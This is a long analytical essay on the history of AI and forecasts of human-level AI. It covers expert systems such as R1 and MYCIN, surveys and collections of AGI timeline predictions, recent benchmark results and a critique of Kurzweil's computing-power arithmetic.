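Nilsson and his colleagues at SRI, looking for work that DARPA didn't have to approve, first proposed an expert system for controlling insect pests, but nobody would fund it. The US Geological Survey did pay for PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding minerals. Its rules came from geologists. One rule was that rocks with crystal-shaped cavities suggest sulfides. In the early 1980s, drilling at Mount Tolman in Washington State confirmed PROSPECTOR's prediction of where more of a known molybdenum deposit lay.

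R1 was the first expert system to succeed commercially. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose customers could order computers in many combinations of parts. R1 checked each order, added any missing parts and worked out how to arrange everything in the cabinets. DEC began using it in 1980. Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, though other accounts give $25 million.

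| System | Work began | Task | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | 1965 | Finding the structure of molecules | Chemists used many of its programs |
| Systran | 1968 | Translating Russian into English | US Air Force, from 1970 |
| MYCIN | Early 1970s | Choosing antibiotics | None in routine care |
| PROSPECTOR | Mid-1970s | Finding minerals | Trials at a few sites |
| R1 | 1978 | Configuring computers | DEC, from 1980 |

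By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in operation. The chemical company DuPont had 100 and was developing 500 more. It estimated its savings at $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 for each system in use, so R1 was far from typical. Most of these programs were probably modest aids to a single job, which may be why DuPont could afford to build so many. Russell and Norvig wrote that nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group and was using or investigating expert systems.

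McCarthy's date is therefore about right for the research and roughly a decade early for most industrial use. A few practical systems did go into service in the 1970s. Systran, a commercial translation program, survived ALPAC because the Air Force wanted rough translations of Russian documents quickly and would accept the errors. From 1977 the Canadian government used Météo to translate weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence, so Météo could translate them well without the general knowledge of the world that Bar-Hillel thought good translation required.

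### Boom years with a smaller goal

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described the same period as a departure from AI's original main goal, which was to give programs the general problem-solving abilities of humans. In his account, the field shifted to "performance programs" with highly specialised skills. He dated the change to some time in the 1970s, according to Muehlhauser, and one of his explanations was that general systems were very hard to build.

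In his later history, though, Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI. He thought the promise of applications had kept overall funding up even though the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report had made basic research harder to pay for. Both accounts can be true, because a field can grow while it lowers its aims. Membership of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1980, rose from about 5,000 to a peak of 16,421 in 1987 and later fell back to around 5,000. Most of the new members came from industry and government agencies. Nilsson ran SRI's AI centre in the early 1980s and suspected that colleagues elsewhere in the institute mainly wanted him to "sprinkle a little AI" on their proposals to attract government sponsors.

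The boom did move researchers on to more realistic problems. Nilsson (2013) wrote in *Applications and Specializations* that until about the early 1970s most AI research had dealt with "toy" problems such as puzzles and games. One exception he named was LUNAR, a program that answered questions in English about the rocks from the first Moon landing. It successfully answered 78% of the questions that geologists put to it at a conference in January 1971. But when someone asked what a breccia (a kind of rock) was, LUNAR replied with a sample's catalogue number, S10018, and when asked what S10018 was, it replied "S10018". Its designer, William Woods, explained that the program did not take into account the purpose behind a question.

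Some researchers came to believe that limits like these would last a long time. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a well-known program that could discuss a set of toy blocks in English and move them about, but later gave up this line of research. In 2004 he wrote in an email that bridging the gap between such programs and the human brain might take "decades or more". In the meantime, he thought, AI researchers had turned to more achievable goals in less ambitious niches.

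Other projects still aimed at general intelligence throughout the boom. Allen Newell, who had helped to write the General Problem Solver, developed Soar in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. They described it in 1987 as "an architecture for general intelligence". When Soar could not select its next step, it treated that difficulty as a new problem, and then stored the solution as a rule for similar situations. They also tested it on part of the commercial work that R1 did.

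Cyc, the store of common-sense facts that McCarthy mentioned in his lecture, began in 1984 under Douglas Lenat. Lenat thought expert systems failed so easily outside their subjects because they lacked the knowledge everyone takes for granted, and he proposed having people enter it by hand. The project started at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's "Fifth Generation" programme. From 1982 the Japanese government spent about $380 million over ten years on computers that were supposed to reason from large stores of knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. Nilsson reports that the software had no notable applications and that ordinary workstations overtook the specialised machines.

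These projects, like McCarthy's own work on common sense, are exceptions to the turn that Nilsson described in 1995. None came close to producing a system with a person's range of abilities, so the researchers who chose expert systems do not seem to have missed an easier route.

### Whether narrow research leads to general AI

In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy (1998) doubted that much short-term research would lead to human-level AI, and added that the researchers didn't claim it would. He also complained that the newer, narrower definitions of AI, when taken seriously, impeded progress, "especially by students".

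John McCarthy's best example is in his 1984 paper *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were over. Cholera kills by dehydration, so the urgent treatment is to replace fluids. MYCIN had rules about organisms and drugs but had none about events happening over time or what it means for a patient to die.

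McCarthy accepted that MYCIN could be useful to doctors who understood its limits, since a doctor would know to treat the dehydration. But in his later terms, the program was confined to a "bounded" situation. A rule about fluids would fix the cholera case, yet MYCIN would still fail in the next situation nobody had foreseen.

McCarthy's doubt has held up well for expert systems. Large language models, today's most general AI systems, take little from the rules of MYCIN or R1. But they take a great deal from other applied research of the same period, particularly research on speech recognition.

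In 1972 Frederick Jelinek joined IBM and began leading a group that wanted computers to take dictation. Many words sound alike, so the group had the computer estimate how likely each word was, given the words just before it. A computer cannot tell "two" from "too" by sound, but "two" is far more likely after "at least". IBM needed the models that made these estimates, called "language models", only to choose between similar sounds. Modern language models get much of their ability from training on a very similar task, predicting the next piece of a text, but they are vastly larger and have much more text to go on.

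At Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained neural networks to read handwritten postcodes, and their later systems read cheques for banks. In 2012 a much larger network of the same general type won a contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Around the same time, neural networks were replacing older methods in commercial speech recognition. Companies invested heavily in neural networks because of these successes, well before anyone had a general system to sell.

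The basic design of large language models came from research on machine translation, a field ALPAC had found disappointing. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called "attention" to a translation network, which gave more weight to the relevant words of the original sentence as the network produced each translated word. Three years later, researchers at Google built a network, the Transformer, almost entirely around attention and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Nearly all large language models now use some version of the Transformer.

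This is strong evidence against the idea that narrow work cannot lead to general systems, and it also weakens McCarthy's remark about what the researchers claimed. Jelinek's group did not claim to be on a path to human-level AI either. But general systems did not come from applied research alone. Many of the people who developed neural networks wanted to understand learning or the brain, and they kept working through years of little commercial interest. The practical tasks provided data, money and a clear way to compare methods.

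McCarthy could reply that language models are not on the path to human-level AI either, since he expected bigger neural nets to fail without fundamental new ideas. Whether attention counts as such an idea is debatable. His cholera example is less of a problem for these systems, because a current language model asked how to treat the disease will normally recommend replacing fluids first, without anyone having written a rule for it.

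In 1995 Nilsson claimed that AI was beginning a new transition, back towards programs of general, humanlike competence, and that these would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. He was early, since narrow systems dominated the field for at least another two decades. But his description fits current language models well, as they routinely use search engines, calculators and theorem provers for work that those programs do better.

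## What surveys and collections of forecasts show

Most computer scientists of the early 1970s were less optimistic about human-level AI than Simon and Minsky had been. The earliest known survey dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence said when they expected computers to match an adult human. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results in *Nature*. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page from a project that studies AI forecasts, notes that he wrote little about the method and that someone else may have run the poll. Muehlhauser gives the shares, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

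| Time expected | Share | Years covered | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Right so far |

The third group deserves credit for caution, but "more than 50 years" is an easy forecast to get right because it covers anyone who expected human-level AI in 2023 or at any later date.

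The table may make the middle group's forecasts look a little worse than they were. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, thinks the respondents had only five options, apparently with nothing between twenty and fifty years. A person who chose fifty could have meant 35 years or "about fifty", and a forecast of about fifty years would be only slightly overdue in 2026.

Grace also points out that the median answer of fifty years was longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty years. About half of the respondents to a separate question thought the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs was negligible, and most of the rest thought it was substantial.

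### A collection of published predictions

Muehlhauser knew of no other survey of this kind until 2005, so the evidence for the decades in between consists mostly of individual statements. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions, going back to 1950, that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

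Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, so "2020 to 2040" became 2030. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He didn't adjust the dates of forecasts for something above or below human level, because there were about as many of each. For vaguer phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the forecaster meant a range or a deadline.

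The predicted dates were so scattered that forecasters often differed by fifty years. However, in 34 of the 95 predictions (36%), the forecaster expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. One cynical explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

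They also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed. This is less damning than it sounds, because a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, which excludes forecasts for the distant future. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is different from comparing old ones with new ones.

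Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback. People also predict "grind", a known amount of hard work, much better than they predict insight. Video games often come out late but rarely decades late, whereas mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who uses the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive is treating it as grind, and needs to show that no new insight is required. McCarthy had made much the same point when he said AI needed Einsteins before a Manhattan Project.

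### Experts and non-experts

The best-known finding in the 2012 paper, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Another column recorded how the forecaster had reached the prediction, and 62 of its entries read "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had reported the same number of experts, along with 33 non-experts.

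"Expert authority" apparently meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the forecaster was an expert relying on intuition or a layman quoting one. Predictions that an expert supported with an argument went into the other group, so Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote *Life*'s article about Shakey, was among the "experts". In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and explained that he had coded the data one way and a misunderstanding had followed. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

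*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites a later version of the paper for the claim that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable, even though that result is false and has been corrected.

Armstrong did a new comparison for Grace, this time sorting people by what they worked on:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
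|---|---:|---:|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, but AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers and nine "others", so one person could change a group's percentage by about ten points. The AGI researchers' optimism is also hard to interpret. They may know more about the problem, or people who already believe AGI is near may be more likely to work on it.

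We also can't infer much about the general public from the pessimism of the nine "others". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) put the question to much larger groups, and its non-experts expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than its experts did.

### Predictions and the forecaster's lifetime

In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed another explanation for optimistic dates. Under his "Maes-Garreau law", named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, people predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death.

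Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* instead compared forecasters' ages with the number of years they thought AI would take. If forecasters tended to predict AI near the end of their lives, a 60-year-old would expect it roughly thirty years sooner than a 30-year-old, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, or practically zero.

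Kelly's law therefore fails in its strict form. A looser version, that people like to predict AI at some point before they die, is harder to rule out, because a forecast of twenty years puts AI within the life expectancy of almost anyone under sixty, whatever their motives. But if the looser version were true, older people would probably give somewhat shorter forecasts, and in this collection they did not.

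### Who the forecasters were

Muehlhauser's objection applies to all of these results. He sorted the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' edited version of the collection and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists and 18 by futurists who had met on a few mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

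Muehlhauser puts the number of remaining forecasts at 29, but it should be 19. The three groups add up to 46, so 29 more would make 75 in total, not 65. His "about 70%" agrees with a total of 65, since 46 out of 65 is 71%.

The collection also drew on one social circle, whose forecasts were easy to gather. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the group of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other contacts, such as in machine learning, would have found rather different forecasts. While reading for other purposes, he came across several that were missing from the collection.

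AI Impacts had already cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also replaced Armstrong's single year for each prediction with two: the latest year by which the person implied that AI was still unlikely, and the earliest by which they implied it was likely. This avoids Armstrong's use of midpoints, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant nearly the same thing. The new medians were 2033 and 2037, a little later than the 2030 from Armstrong's method.

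The edited collection gives some support to the pioneers' reputation for optimism. All six predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median for the whole collection. This would happen by chance only (1/2)^6 = 1.6% of the time. Otherwise, predictions made before and after 2000 looked a similar distance ahead.

People who volunteer a prediction in public are also unusual. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, typically by around a decade, and the rest roughly agreed with them. People who expect AI soon have more exciting news to announce, so surveys are probably a better guide to what most researchers think.

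### Surveys and their wording

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted 19 surveys that asked when HLMI or AGI would arrive. One of the most cited is *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, for which Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that HLMI would arrive by some date between 2040 and 2050. But only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and some of the others had attended AGI conferences.

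A survey's answer options can make opinions look more sceptical than they are. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. The "more than 25 years" group could include optimists, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in 2500.

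Katja Grace's surveys are the best evidence on how wording affects forecasts because she and her colleagues have repeated the same questions since 2016. They invite researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Each time, they ask some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. Scott Alexander gives the 2016 medians in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Grace and her colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 medians, and Portfolio reported the latest ones.

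| Survey answered | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Eight years of progress in AI, including the release of ChatGPT, brought the forecast for tasks forward by 19 years. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes the date by at least 56 years in every survey, so a headline that gives only one of the two dates leaves out most of the uncertainty.

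Researchers also contradict themselves on smaller questions. In 2016, they typically said AI would have a 50% chance of mastering a certain kind of image classification by 2020. When the question was how likely this was by 2026, the typical answer was also 50%. Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about such dates and made up an answer on the spot. This seems plausible, since designing better vision software doesn't require knowing when machines will replace surgeons.

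### The forecasts of 2026

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. It defined AGI as AI that performs better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

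The "if" matters. An expert who held both of the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

so this expert's date for an even chance would be later than 2050. The institute itself has suggested that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions for accuracy, expect general AI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. According to Alexander, the weaker system must pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The stronger one must answer specialist questions from every field, pass job interviews for programmers and build a Lego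 model. Both must also pass a Turing test and explain their choices to the judges.

These definitions explain part of the gap between 2032 and 2050. A machine could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still be a worse lawyer or manager than the best tenth of people in those jobs. The forecasters also differ, since anyone can join Metaculus.

Metaculus dates have moved too much to inspire great confidence. The forecast for the weaker system began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell steeply again around April 2022, when Google published results for a larger model. Alexander thought those results mostly confirmed what people already believed. Some forecasters defended the change. One argued that Google now seemed able to improve its models just by adding computing power.

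### How short-range forecasts have scored

Some forecasts of smaller advances in AI can already be checked, unlike those for 2050. Grace's 2016 survey asked researchers to predict 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked their forecasts in 2023 and found them remarkably accurate. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. The researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the essay.

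In 2022 a mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions and did much worse. All nine milestones that Alexander counted as achieved came sooner than they expected, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, achieved five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program had beaten leading professionals in 2019.

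Alexander's explanation is that researchers have a habitual answer for each level of difficulty. They say that something that sounds moderately hard is five to ten years away, whatever the year. That answer happened to be about right in 2016. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had kept giving the same number of years.

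The forecasts about mathematics may turn out to be much further off. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the 2022 group said 2037. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and journals have not had time to review the manuscripts. If even a few are good enough for the top journals, the 2016 group's forecast was forty years too late.

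Hobbyist and professional forecasters have also had mixed results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors went in opposite directions, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

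They were not very informative, however. Prieto scored them on a scale where zero means doing no better than spreading bets evenly over the possible range. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across Metaculus. He cautioned that some of the questions had little to do with AI. One set concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

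Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed more recent forecasts from 421 people who had predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
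| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the main national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

Even this optimistic group underestimated progress on three of the seven measures, most of all on revenue. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, which gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many forecasters would have been too low even with the correct figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold.

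The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many of them had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

Flaws in SWE-bench may partly explain why forecasters overestimated scores on it. Epoch AI doubted this in its review, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and reported faulty test cases in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as little as 84%, below the forecast of 88%.

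These results give little reason to prefer early or late dates for human-level AI. People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Those who expected it sooner also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think they leave out most of what makes human work difficult.

### Whether human-level AI has already arrived

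In 2026 some people began to argue that the date had passed. The dispute sharpened in September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". This ARC Prize Foundation benchmark tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. In March, the best score by a leading model had been about 0.5%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores for Astra, published on the same day. The model scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to it, but 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models fairly. The first score is more useful to people who care about what a complete system can do, and the second to those who want to know how much the model itself can work out.

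The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's claims, disputed that it was. A system can pass a good test of learning and still fail at much of what people do for a living. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Agents that need this much help do not seem to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, or the standard of machines that do every task unaided.

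The case that AGI already exists is strongest if AGI means matching an educated adult on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Aguilera Briones found that current systems met that kind of definition but failed others, including those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The second finding relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results weaken it. They don't settle which definition to use, which is probably why 22.3% of the researchers in Cybernews's October poll said that AGI already exists while most of the rest did not.

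## Kurzweil's argument from computing power and the record of his predictions

Ray Kurzweil has published the arithmetic behind his date for human-level AI, which people who answer surveys on the subject rarely do. He has kept to that date, 2029, since 1999. The deadlines for more than two hundred of his smaller predictions have passed, and other people have graded them.

### What Kurzweil says doubles

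Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He added that the growth rate itself rises, so doubling times get shorter. He thought this "law" applied to evolution in general, but most of his figures are about computing and communications:

| What grows | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---:|
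| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | Around 2001 | 1 year |
| Transistors on a chip | Since the mid-1970s | 2 years |
| Power of wireless communication | Around 2001 | 10–11 months |
| Overall rate of technical progress | Around 2001 | 10 years |

The computing figures come from a chart of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. The devices on the chart used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually stops improving, but he thought a new one always replaces it. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come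 next.

The last row of the table is the hardest to test. Kurzweil calculated that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. With a constant ten-year doubling time, the figure would be closer to 15,000 years. Nobody can check either figure, because technical progress as a whole has no unit.

The essay gives no doubling time for the performance of AI. The closest thing is a small table about speech recognition software, in which the vocabulary grew from 1,000 words in 1985 to 100,000 in 2000. That works out at

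15 ÷ log₂(100) ≈ 2.3 years

per doubling, which happens to be close to the two years that McCarthy attributed to him. But it is one feature of one kind of program. For accuracy, which matters more to users, Kurzweil wrote only "Poor", "Fair" and "Good".

In 2004, the year of McCarthy's lecture, Kurzweil also stated his law for Edge's *What's Your Law?*, an online collection of scientists' personal laws, writing that technology "seeks to improve capabilities in an exponential fashion". A reader could take "capabilities" to include intelligence, but this isn't a claim that AI performance doubles every two years. Even for hardware, his doubling time at that point was one year, so McCarthy's sentence is best treated as a loose paraphrase.

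### Why he expected growth to speed up

Kurzweil supported his chart with a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to the computing power they have:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Under these assumptions, V and W both grow exponentially at a constant rate. Kurzweil then supposed that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, and the growth rate rises exponentially. He called this "double exponential" growth. The last line of his algebra contains an error and gives a slower growth, an exponential in t², but his equations do lead to the double exponential.

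The second assumption is the weak one. It implies that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries instead get harder in proportion to existing knowledge, so that dW/dt = c₂V/W, then since V = c₁W, knowledge grows at the constant rate c₁c₂ and computing power grows linearly. Computing power grew faster than that in the 20th century, but the model gives no reason to think that discoveries will never get harder, and Kurzweil did not defend the assumption.

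### Calculating the date

His argument for a date has five steps:

1. The computing power that $1,000 buys will keep growing exponentially, even when the present technology reaches its limits.
2. The human brain performs a finite number of calculations per second.
3. It is therefore possible to calculate when $1,000 will buy as many.
4. Research on the brain will supply the software.
5. Machines will reach human level by 2029, and the "singularity" will follow in 2045.

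For the second step, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

For the third, he fitted a formula to his data for the 20th century. If Y is the year, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11).

This gives about 2.5 billion for 2000, with a doubling time of roughly 14 months. It reaches 2 × 10^16 in late 2023, when the doubling time has fallen to 11 months.

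A constant doubling time makes it easier to see which of his numbers matter. Going from 2.5 × 10^9 to his brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 takes about 23 doublings, and a tenfold error in that estimate adds or removes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 of them.

| Calculations per second in the brain | Date with one-year doublings | Date with two-year doublings |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 × 10^15 | 2020 | 2039 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil's estimate) | 2023 | 2046 |
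| 2 × 10^17 | 2026 | 2052 |

Kurzweil was right that the date does not depend much on the estimate of the brain's complexity. He estimated that even if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thought, the delay would be only about nine years, because doubling times would keep shrinking. The doubling time matters far more, since changing it from one year to two postpones the date by 23 years.

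Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards also make a generous allowance for special hardware. They assume the simple sums that neural networks use, which he thought chips could perform at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary calculations. By his own account, this assumption brings the dates forward by about six years.

The hardware has arrived later than Kurzweil forecast. He expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, but the fastest one did not pass it on the standard speed test until 2013. His price forecast was further off. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card of 2022 cost about $900 in 2000 dollars and performed around 8 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, so $1,000 bought about 1/200 of the computing power that his formula gives for the end of 2023. With the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, the figure was about 1/30,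 or five doublings short.

### Moravec's earlier version

Hans Moravec had already made much of this argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He too charted machines from mechanical calculators onwards and found that the computing power a dollar bought had risen about a thousandfold every twenty years, doubling about every two years.

Moravec estimated the brain's capacity from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Machine vision researchers knew roughly how much computing a program needed to detect edges and movement about as well as the retina does. He scaled this up to the size of the whole brain and got 10^13 calculations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate to 10^14 and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

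Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates are close together partly by coincidence. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times the one in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), but he offset the difference by assuming faster doubling. With Moravec's estimate, Kurzweil's formula would have given 2013 as the year a $1,000 machine would match the brain's computing power.

The computing power needed to match the brain is still uncertain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed. Kurzweil's estimate lies between these two figures. Kurzweil also wrote, citing Moravec, that efficient simulations of brain regions seemed to need about 1,000 times less computing than his method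 of counting connections implied.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil calculated the second date in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and people to spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform

(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 = 10^35

calculations per second. He put the capacity of all human brains together at about 10^26, so the new machines would have a billion times as much.

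*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which sets out a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, explains that the name "singularity" comes from the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually by shooting off to infinity. Kurzweil's function never does this. He acknowledged in 2001 that growth would stay finite and that the break would be one only "from our currently limited perspective". The calculation therefore can't single out 2045. Kurzweil chose that year because he thought the change would be profound by then. Someone who thought a thousandfold advantage was profound enough could have chosen a date about ten years earlier.

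The calculation also counts all this computing power as intelligence, so a billion idle or badly programmed machines would add as much to the total as a billion highly intelligent ones.

### Whether the software would follow

Kurzweil agreed with McCarthy that faster hardware would not be enough. He called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and wrote that the software mattered even more. McCarthy saw no way to predict when researchers would have the new ideas they needed, but Kurzweil thought they could find them in the brain.

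Kurzweil expected researchers to scan brains in ever finer detail, work out the method each region used, and reproduce those methods in machines. He predicted that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections up close. His best example of existing progress was Lloyd Watts's software model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds.

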